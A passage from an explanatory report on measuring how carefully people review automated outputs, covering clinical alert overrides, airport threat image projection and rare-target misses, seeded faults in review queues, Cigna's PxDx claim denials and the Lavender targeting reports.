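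Researchers can separate practice from inattention only by using alerts with known right answers. Baysari and colleagues had 127 university students enter 60 drug orders in a training version of a real prescribing system, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders. Everyone then entered 20 more orders and saw the same ten alerts, half of which pointed to a real error.

| Alerts in the first phase | Median dwell time in the second phase | Correct responses in the second phase |
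|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% of orders | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% of orders | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts were about five seconds faster but no less accurate, and dwell time did not predict whether a response was correct. Overriding every alert would have scored only 50%, so most students were using the information they were given. But they did worse when the right answer was to cancel the order, and nobody monitored what they read. The result may not carry over to doctors who have seen thousands of alerts.

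### Two accounts of alert fatigue

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a loosely used term. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) quotes a definition in which a clinician responds less and less to a type of alert through repeated exposure. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) calls this desensitisation and contrasts it with another explanation, cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and useful alerts get lost among useless ones. A hospital could counter desensitisation by changing how an old alert looks, but to counter overload it would have to send fewer uninformative alerts.

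Ancker and colleagues tested both accounts with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The data covered about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. They measured the share of alerts that clinicians accepted, not how long clinicians took to respond.

For reminders, the results mostly supported the overload explanation. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14% at four. The rate was a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, which left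 little room for any factor to lower the rate.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by checking whether clinicians accepted newly introduced reminders less often over time. Only six reminders had enough data, from 46 clinicians, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance may have fallen because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation in general. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of clinical trial recruitment alerts in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

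Ancker and colleagues count repeated alerts towards overload because they usually carry little new information, but repetition should also cause desensitisation. If a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, later repeats for the same patient were overridden 88% of the time, compared with 52% if the clinician had accepted the first one. This could reflect habit or a settled opinion about the patient. It is unclear which from the records, because nobody judged whether the overrides were right.

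### When overriding is the right answer

Some alerts deserve a quick dismissal. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment they had already completed. Many alerts that work as designed are unhelpful too. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

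Expert reviewers usually judge an override by reading the patient's chart and comparing the decision with clinical guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies, with override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that experts considered appropriate varied even more:

| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
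|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

A 90% override rate could therefore reflect either a bad alert system or careless clinicians. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues (2013) reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates for drug interaction alerts. Even in this group, experts judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 were potentially serious, and 45 of them put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

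An override doesn't always mean the clinician ignored the warning either. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 60% of alerts about treating high blood pressure, and the most common reason was that they would measure the pressure again. Logs can also overstate acceptance. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department. The log listed 182 of them as not overridden, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor had kept the order or entered the same one again within 48 hours.

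Researchers can check whether overrides vary with the facts of the case without doing a full expert review. Masud and colleagues examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023 at a hospital in Alabama, where clinicians overrode 98.9%. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, which suggests that many of the warnings were false alarms. But the override rate was almost the same whether the patient had received the drug (98.9%) or had no record of it (98.8%), and it was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Automatic dismissal would produce this pattern, although the result would be similar if nearly all the alerts were useless.

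*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports much more selective overrides of warnings that a patient's genes may affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and 4% of those for other patients. Some of that gap may reflect differences between specialties, since emergency clinicians overrode 4% of alerts and family and internal medicine clinicians overrode 52%. Still, the gap could not have occurred if clinicians had dismissed every alert unread.

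### Adding a verdict to the time

Without expert verdicts, dwell time mainly sets an upper limit on how long someone could have spent reading the alert that time. It can also help identify alerts to reconsider, such as those routinely closed in under two seconds, which Elias and colleagues suggest hospitals review. But an alert can work even when clinicians acknowledge it within seconds. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) reports a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge an alert about treating sinusitis. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% before the alert to 30% after it. Other aspects of sinusitis care, tracked for comparison, did not change significantly.

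The meaning of a short response time depends on whether experts judge the override appropriate. If the alert was useless, overriding it in two seconds was correct, and the alert should be fixed. A two-second override is much stronger evidence of inattention when the warning should have changed the prescription, especially if the clinician had never seen that warning for that patient. If the same mistake took thirty seconds, the clinician may have read the warning and misjudged it, or may have been talking to a nurse.

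However, pooling the verdicts on all the alerts has the same problem as overall accuracy. Park and colleagues judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, so a doctor who overrode every alert without looking would have scored 92.7%. Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. The experts also disagreed fairly often before they settled on a verdict. Their agreement on whether the doctor had responded appropriately was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected.

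Few studies combine response times with verdicts on whether the responses were appropriate. Park and colleagues didn't record times, while Elias and colleagues recorded only times and couldn't do so for drug interaction alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only three of 22 systematic reviews reported how often overrides were inappropriate. They propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which would require verdicts at both points. The main difficulty is collecting relevant alerts, because at the rate Park and colleagues found, experts would have to review about 2,700 alerts to find 200 on which a quick override would have been a mistake.

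## Airport baggage screening: planted threats and the effect of rarity

Airport security screeners clear hundreds of harmless bags in a row, much as reviewers approve hundreds of sound automated outputs. Real weapons are too rare to show which screeners would notice one, so airports plant threats. During ordinary screening, software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener flags them. A hospital that wants to know how often clinicians wrongly dismiss alerts has to search thousands of alerts for the few that mattered. Airports avoid that search because they know which images they altered.

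### How threat image projection works

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how threat image projection (TIP) works. The software has a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats. For some bags, it picks a threat, sets its position and angle, and merges it with the image of the bag. It has to adjust the threat's colour and brightness for whatever the threat overlaps, and process both images in the same way, or the threat will look pasted in.

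The insertion rate is the share of bags that get a planted threat. If the rate is one bag in 50, a screener who inspects 1,000 bags sees about 20 planted threats. When the screener flags one, the software immediately shows that it was fictional. The screener's score, or hit rate, is the share of planted threats the screener flags, which is a catch rate measured on seeded errors.

Many countries require airports to use TIP. At many European airports, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass an image test before going back to the X-ray machine. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in the United States, based on monthly scores.

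Screeners usually score high on planted images. The average hit rate was 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, from covert tests in which investigators carried fake weapons through American checkpoints. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because covert tests cover the whole checkpoint and use deliberately hidden weapons. Still, a good score on planted images doesn't guarantee that screeners will catch a weapon someone has tried to hide.

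### Why people miss rare things

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) summarises the experiment that drew attention to rarity, in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images somewhat like those at an airport. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After a long run of correct "no target" answers, people gave that answer faster and faster, until they were giving up in less time than it takes on average to find a target. Psychologists call the rise in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

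The rarity of threats affects professionals too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested newly trained American airport screeners on simulated bags and found that they were better at detecting threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift in criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from everything else, did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. Most reviewers get no such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate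 the effect of rarity on them.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people also looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rarer. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, people missed 32% of the targets under ordinary conditions. In more than half of those cases they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it but answered that there was no target.

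### Does slowing people down help?

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested whether people would miss fewer rare targets if they were given "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but miss rates stayed relatively high. The same paper tested several other remedies, such as having two people search together. The only one that helped was a short burst of images in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms.

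Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were slips of the finger, in which someone who had pressed "absent" hundreds of times in a row pressed it again just before realising that a target was there. They asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
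|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people who could correct their answers fixed almost two-thirds of their misses. They rarely used the correction key for anything else, and nobody told them when they had made a mistake, so they must have noticed the tools themselves. People who couldn't correct their answers slowed down by 161 milliseconds on average after missing a rare tool, which suggests that some of them had noticed it too late.

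Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity doesn't raise the error rate when people can correct themselves is slightly too strong, because the miss rate after corrections still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but the group had only ten people. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied with a paper whose title gives its main finding, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. The eye-tracking results also count against slips as a general explanation, because people can't correct a miss on a target they never looked at. Slips are most likely in fast, repetitive work. People in the tool experiment answered in under three seconds on average, while airport screeners take about three to five seconds per bag and radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds per scan.

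The speeding tickets may have failed for reasons that also apply to minimum review times. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may have been distracted by watching the clock, or may have waited before starting to search. The extra time may also have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent". Lijo's search formula, with two terms added, shows why waiting doesn't help:

chance of catching a fault within time t = p × [1 − exp(−(t − t₀)/s)]

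Here s is the average search time, which Lijo calls κ, t₀ is the time spent on anything other than searching, and p is the chance that the reviewer recognises and reports a fault after finding it. With t₀ at 1 second, s at 3 seconds and p at 0.8, the reviewer catches 51% of faults in 4 seconds, 69% in 7 and 79% in 13. A rule that makes the reviewer wait three seconds before searching raises t and t₀ equally, so the catch rate stays the same. However long the reviewer searches, the catch rate can't exceed p, which is 80% here. If rarity makes the reviewer more reluctant to report a fault, p falls and so does this limit.

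Having less time seems to make screening worse. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that people under high time pressure searched a smaller area before declaring a bag clear and were less accurate.

### What makes a planted fault a fair test

A seeded error should look like a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. In 24% of the images, the threat lay at an implausible angle or seemed to pass through another object. In 26%, the scene was unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. Screeners found at least one of these problems in 65% of the images of trays of loose belongings, but in only 8% of the images of bags. A screener who learns to spot these flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Real faults that reviewers missed in the past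 are probably the best source of seeds for a code review queue, because they already look like the agent's work.

Seeds should also vary in difficulty. A weapon is harder to find at an unusual angle, behind other objects or in a cluttered bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each threat image from the share of its appearances that screeners at the airport had missed. Each image had appeared 376 times a year on average. An auditor can use such miss rates to make scores fairer. If one screener is shown threats that colleagues miss 5% of the time and another is shown threats that colleagues miss 25% of the time, scores of 95% and 75% are equally good.

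Planted faults that are easy to see are the most useful for detecting inattention. According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but tend to miss the same hard-to-see ones repeatedly. A reviewer who often misses obvious faults probably isn't looking properly, while one who misses only subtle faults may need training or better tools.

Reviewers must not be able to predict which items are planted. If planted items always arrive on Monday morning, or make the page load slowly, the test measures whether the reviewer has noticed the pattern. Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners, who all said that no computer noise or delay gave the planted threats away.

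A planted threat or error must not cause harm if the reviewer misses it. In baggage screening, a planted gun is only an image on the screen, so missing it puts no weapon on the plane. A bug planted in a code review is riskier, because an approved change may go straight into use. The software has to block the planted bug automatically, even if the reviewer approves it.

Finally, the test needs a false rejection rate, which the TIP score does not include. Airports can measure it separately, because searching a flagged bag by hand shows whether it was harmless. In other queues, someone has to confirm that a sample of ordinary items is sound, then count how many the reviewer rejects.

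### Seeding changes the behaviour it measures

Adding faults to a queue makes faults more common, and people catch a larger share of common faults. Becker and colleagues measured this by having 102 students do a simpler task, looking for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. For about half the students, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, which raised the T's overall frequency to 25%. The other students got their extra displays in a single block. Both groups caught more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than without the extra ones, and their average time to declare a display clear rose from 2.76 to 2.99 seconds.

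In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students caught more of that kind but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at items resembling the target planted most often, which may explain this result. They looked at no more items before declaring a display clear. A fourth experiment indicated that the benefit of planting targets came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback.

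Researchers disagree about whether interventions like this improve sensitivity or only make people readier to report a target (a change in criterion). Becker and colleagues favour sensitivity because false alarms did not rise, but false alarms were so rare that an increase would have been easy to miss. In the eye-tracking experiment, the catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. If the false alarm rate had started at 1%, a change in criterion alone could have produced that increase while raising false alarms to only about 1.8%. The eye movements are better evidence that the search itself improved. Caruso and colleagues attribute the benefit of short bursts of common targets to a change in criterion. They also describe an experiment in which telling people they had missed targets that were never there made them catch more real ones.

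Reviewers' scores on a seeded queue may therefore overstate how well they would do on an unseeded one. Seeding another 1% of items changes the fault rate little if 5% are already faulty, but makes faults about eleven times as common if only 0.1% are. Airports mostly avoid this problem by seeding all the time, so screeners are tested under their normal working conditions. A company that seeds its queue for only one week measures its reviewers when they are more alert than usual.

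Some safety researchers would plant dummy items solely to improve detection. Godwin (2009) suggests that showing airport screeners more of them could do this. The gain isn't assured, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases in simulated breast screening was no better than having two people read each scan. The planted items also have to include the rarest kinds of fault. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports very poor detection of the rarest items across millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security.

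### How many seeds a score needs

If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 seeds, their true catch rate could easily be much higher or lower than 80%. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for larger numbers of seeds, and the number of reviews needed to collect that many seeds if one item in 50 is a seed.

| Seeds caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44–97% | 500 |
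| 40 of 50 | 66–90% | 2,500 |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% | 5,000 |
| 160 of 200 | 74–85% | 10,000 |
| 320 of 400 | 76–84% | 20,000 |

At forty reviews a day, collecting 100 seeds takes 125 working days. Small samples are especially unfair when a score has consequences. Suppose a company retrains anyone who catches fewer than 8 of 10 seeds in a month. A good reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% has a 7% chance of failing in any month and a 58% chance of failing at least once in a year. A poor reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% passes in about one month out of six. With 100 seeds and the same 80% pass mark, the good reviewer would fail about once in a thousand tests and the poor one would almost never pass.

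Identifying a reviewer who approves everything takes far fewer seeds. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would miss three seeds in a row less than 1% of the time, so three misses on easy seeds are a good reason to look closer. A single catch proves that the reviewer examines at least some items.

Auditors can also pool results across reviewers. Twenty reviewers with ten seeds each give a fairly good estimate of the team's catch rate from 200 seeds, though the range will be somewhat wider than in the table if the reviewers differ a lot. A test with one seed per person, such as one that planted a single dangerous command in each session with a coding agent, can estimate a group's catch rate but not an individual's.

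### Comparing times on seeded and sound items

Seeded faults also make response times easier to interpret. The auditor pairs each seeded item with a sound one of the same type, length and difficulty, ideally the same item without the fault, shown to a different reviewer chosen at random. It is most useful to compare response times on the seeded items a reviewer missed with times on the matching sound items that reviewers approved, because both ended in approval. Times on caught faults are harder to use because a reviewer can stop searching as soon as they find the fault, but may then spend several minutes explaining the rejection.

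| Time on missed seeds, compared with approved sound items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About the same, and too short to read the item | The reviewer approves nearly everything unread |
| About the same, and long enough to read the item | The reviewer reads but doesn't notice the faults, or leaves items open without reading them |
| Shorter | The reviewer reads some items and skips others |
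| Longer | The reviewer notices something odd but approves anyway |

Equal review times for outputs with and without a planted fault mean that the fault didn't affect how long the reviewer spent, but they don't prove rubber-stamping. If both times are long, planting some obvious faults can help show whether the reviewer was reading carefully or had left the page open while answering email. A careful reader should catch the obvious faults and miss mainly the subtle ones, while an inattentive reviewer will miss both.

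Shorter review times on missed seeds than on approved sound items are a sign of selective skipping. Suppose a reviewer approves half the items unread in 3 seconds each and examines the other half for 60 seconds each, catching 90% of the faults and wrongly rejecting 6% of the sound items. Out of 100 seeds, the reviewer misses 50 unread and 5 after reading, and spends an average of about 8 seconds on each of those 55. Out of 100 sound items, the reviewer approves 50 unread and 47 after reading, and spends an average of about 31 seconds on each of those 97. The average is much shorter for missed seeds because nearly all of them come from the unread half.

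An undo button would add useful evidence of attention, because people can notice a fault just after approving it, as the tool experiment showed. A reviewer who quickly reverses an approval was paying some attention.

The comparison needs many missed seeds because response times vary widely. If the logarithms of a reviewer's times have a standard deviation of 0.6, which would be unremarkable, then equal average times on 16 missed seeds and 16 sound items are still compatible with a true ratio of missed-seed time to sound-item time anywhere from about two-thirds to one and a half. A reviewer who typically spends 40 seconds on a sound item could be spending a minute on the seeds they miss, and the difference might not appear in the averages.

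## Insurance denials and military targets: what a reported average can show

Journalists, courts and the people affected by a decision usually can't plant faults in the review queue or see its logs. They may have only one figure, such as an average from a leaked document or an estimate from an interview. Two such figures, neither of them a logged response time, are 1.2 seconds for each claim that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, refused to pay, and 20 seconds for each person an Israeli military system proposed as a target.

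### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

ProPublica reported the 1.2-second average in March 2023, in an investigation with The Capitol Forum based on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

Insurers can refuse to pay for treatment that isn't medically necessary, but many American states require a doctor to review the claim first. Typically a nurse screens the claim and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. Denying a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to find it cheaper to pay many small claims than to deny them. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010, led the team that built PxDx to change that.

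PxDx starts after treatment, when the patient's doctor sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to a medical director as a proposed denial, and the director signs these denials electronically in batches. Former employees said the directors didn't open patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

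The automated output here is a proposed denial, so a director who rubber-stamps it denies the patient's claim. Before PxDx was applied, the lack of review favoured patients. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it then added the test.

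Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One director handled 121,000 in the first two months of 2022, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. A scorecard like this counts the cases a director signed, but it can't show how long any claim took or whether the denial was right.

### Forty hours of work, or seven

At 1.2 seconds each, 121,000 denials take about 40 hours, or one working week out of the two months. The former doctor's account of 50 claims in 10 seconds works out to 0.2 seconds each, or less than seven hours for all 121,000. Both rates could be roughly right if the 10 seconds covers only the clicking and the average includes waiting for batches to load, or if some doctors were slower than others. ProPublica doesn't explain how the 1.2-second average in Cigna's documents was calculated.

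When 50 claims appear together and one click denies them all after 10 seconds, those 10 seconds are the response time for the whole batch. Dividing by 50 gives average throughput, not the time spent on any one claim. In the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients suing Cigna allege that doctors signed hundreds or thousands of denials at a time. For a batch of 1,000, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim would mean 20 minutes in total. The average would be the same whether the doctor spent that time reading a few files properly or read none.

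An average of 0.2 seconds per claim rules out 50 separate decisions, because just seeing a claim and pressing a button can take that long. The doctor could still have checked the batch as a whole. If all 50 claims were for the same blood test with the same routine diagnosis, a doctor could confirm at a glance that the list didn't cover that combination, but could not tell whether one patient's medical history justified the test.

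The average also depends on which claims are counted. Suppose a director spends 12 seconds on each proposed denial, and the software pays nine claims for every one it sends to the director. Dividing the director's time by all ten claims gives an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. ProPublica presents its figure as the time per denial, and former Cigna doctors said the scorecards counted only denials, but Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

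If the scorecards do count denials, they set an upper limit on the average review time. Two months contain about 40 working days, or 320 hours. A director who did nothing else in that time could have spent an average of at most 9.5 seconds on each of 121,000 claims. Working twelve hours a day, seven days a week, would raise the limit to 21 seconds. The average would therefore be very short even if Cigna showed that the 1.2-second figure is wrong.

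### What the match leaves for a doctor to decide

Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as simple software that matches codes, and denies that it is artificial intelligence or an algorithm. A fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, but Cigna's other points matter more. PxDx runs after treatment, so it can't stop anyone from receiving care. It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for a claim it denies. Cigna also says that the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid uses a similar process, but according to ProPublica, that system blocks wrongly coded claims and doesn't reject payment on medical grounds.

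Cigna adds that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its claims. This is compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials every two months, or 1.8 million a year. That is under 1% if Cigna handles more than 180 million claims a year, about ten for each of its 18 million members. The small share limits how many people PxDx affects, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed their claims.

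Code-matching explains the speed. If the list covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses and the bill gives a different one, the test isn't covered, and a doctor who looked at the two codes for ten minutes would reach the same conclusion. An average of 1.2 seconds is therefore strong evidence that doctors didn't consider most patients' medical histories, but it isn't evidence that the denials were wrong. Cigna (2024) relies on a similar point from Muney in its request to dismiss the patients' lawsuit, that PxDx cheaply identified claims Cigna "had a right to deny".

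A correct match can still lead to a wrong denial. The clinic may have entered the wrong diagnosis code, or the list may omit a good reason for the test that appears in the patient's record. A director can find these problems only by looking beyond the codes. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender, so looking at them for longer would not have helped much.

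One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected that his bone pain came from a lack of vitamin D, and the test confirmed it. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor cited the records and so presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds, but was still overruled. This is a single case that journalists chose to report, so it can't show how often PxDx denials were wrong.

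In court, Cigna has described a larger role for the directors. Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denies the allegation about 1.2 seconds. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which contains statements from both sides, Cigna calls the figure inaccurate but does not give another. Cigna also says there that directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

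This account is hard to reconcile with the reported speed. An experienced director might know the policies for 50 procedures by heart and need only a few seconds to read the codes. That would fit within the 9.5-second limit, but hardly within 1.2 seconds and not within 0.2. Either the directors checked each claim and the true average was higher than ProPublica reported, or the average is right and the software was making nearly all the decisions. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials, which supports the second possibility.

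### What the court has ruled so far

The patients sued in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. At this stage a judge generally assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the average was 1.2 seconds.

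One surviving claim concerns the insurance plans' promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because its doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, finding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". That reasoning doesn't depend on how quickly the director pushes it.

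Review time mattered more to the other surviving claim. That claim rests on a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The alleged speed of the reviews had helped them challenge how Cigna made its decisions, but it could not show that Cigna owed them money. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills, and they offered no evidence in response.

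The case has not reached trial, which an earlier order set for 30 November 2027. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties report that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They propose a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients' brief seeking class certification, which would let the patients sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Cigna's opposition would be due by 11 January 2027 and the patients' reply by 15 March. The parties are sharing witnesses with a second lawsuit over PxDx, in Connecticut.

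### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that six Israeli intelligence officers told him the military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. This is one person's estimate of a typical response time, and it doesn't cover every human decision before a strike. The officer said an assessment of the likely harm to civilians was also required.

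For low-ranking suspects, the officers reportedly checked only that the target was a man, which they could do in twenty seconds by listening to the person's voice. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant the system had made a mistake.

The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred of the people it had marked. If that check found 30 errors among 300 people, for example, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%. The mistakes reportedly included police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Many of these people would have been men.

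More time on the same check could not have caught those errors. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 targets are wrong and that 20 of the 100 are women. A perfect check of the target's sex removes the 20 women and leaves 80 wrong targets among the remaining 980, or about 8%. To catch a man the system had mistaken for a militant, the officer would have to examine the intelligence against him or confirm who was using the phone. Twenty seconds is probably too short for either, but the officers' description of the check is more direct evidence that they did neither.

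The Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Neither that rule nor an anonymous officer's recollection can establish whether analysts actually did so. Records of what they opened before approving each target would be better evidence.

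A daily count of targets struck is even weaker evidence of review time. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, reportedly helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken much longer, because analysts could have approved some targets weeks earlier and many teams could have worked at once. In 24 hours, fifty teams could have spent 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. The Cigna scorecards are more useful because they give a count for one doctor over a known period.

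### What turns an average into evidence

An average becomes much more informative when combined with the minimum feasible review time, the least time in which a competent reviewer could open an item, read what matters and decide. The total time spent on real examinations can't exceed the total time worked, so:

share of items examined ≤ average time per item / minimum feasible review time

The table applies this to the director with 121,000 denials, using both the reported average and the 9.5-second limit. The minimum times are only illustrations.

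| Minimum time to open and read a file | Largest share examined at 1.2 s average | Largest share examined at 9.5 s average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% | 95% |
| 30 seconds | 4% | 32% |
| 2 minutes | 1% | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 3% |

The assumption most favourable to Cigna is that the director spent two months of normal working hours on nothing but these files. Even then, if reading a file takes at least 30 seconds, the director left about two-thirds of them unread.

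The formula can only set an upper limit on the share of items examined. When the average is longer than the minimum, reviewers could have properly examined every item, but some will still have read a few slowly and skipped the rest. The limit also depends on what counts as an examination. An average of 20 seconds per target is enough time to check every voice. But if reading the intelligence on a target takes at least ten minutes, officers could have read it for no more than one target in 30.

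The minimum should therefore come from a test. An auditor could ask skilled reviewers to work as fast as they can through files containing planted errors, and find the shortest time at which they still catch most of the errors. The minimum should also include the time the software takes to load a file. It should come from the low end of the results, because an accusation of not reading calls for a strict cut-off.

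Software logs can often show whether a reviewer opened a file. If they show that a director signed a batch of 50 denials without opening any of the files, that is enough to conclude that the director didn't read them, whatever the average time per case. Opening a file doesn't prove that someone read it, so logs are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did.

To find out whether the denials were wrong, doctors who don't work for the insurer would have to review a random sample of denied claims, using the patients' full records and without knowing how the insurer had decided. If they reversed 20 denials out of 200, the true reversal rate would plausibly be between 6% and 15%, or roughly 19,000 to 45,000 of 300,000 denials. The same doctors could also review denials of similar claims from the slower, traditional process. If they reversed about the same share of those, the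 fast process was probably no less accurate than the slow one.

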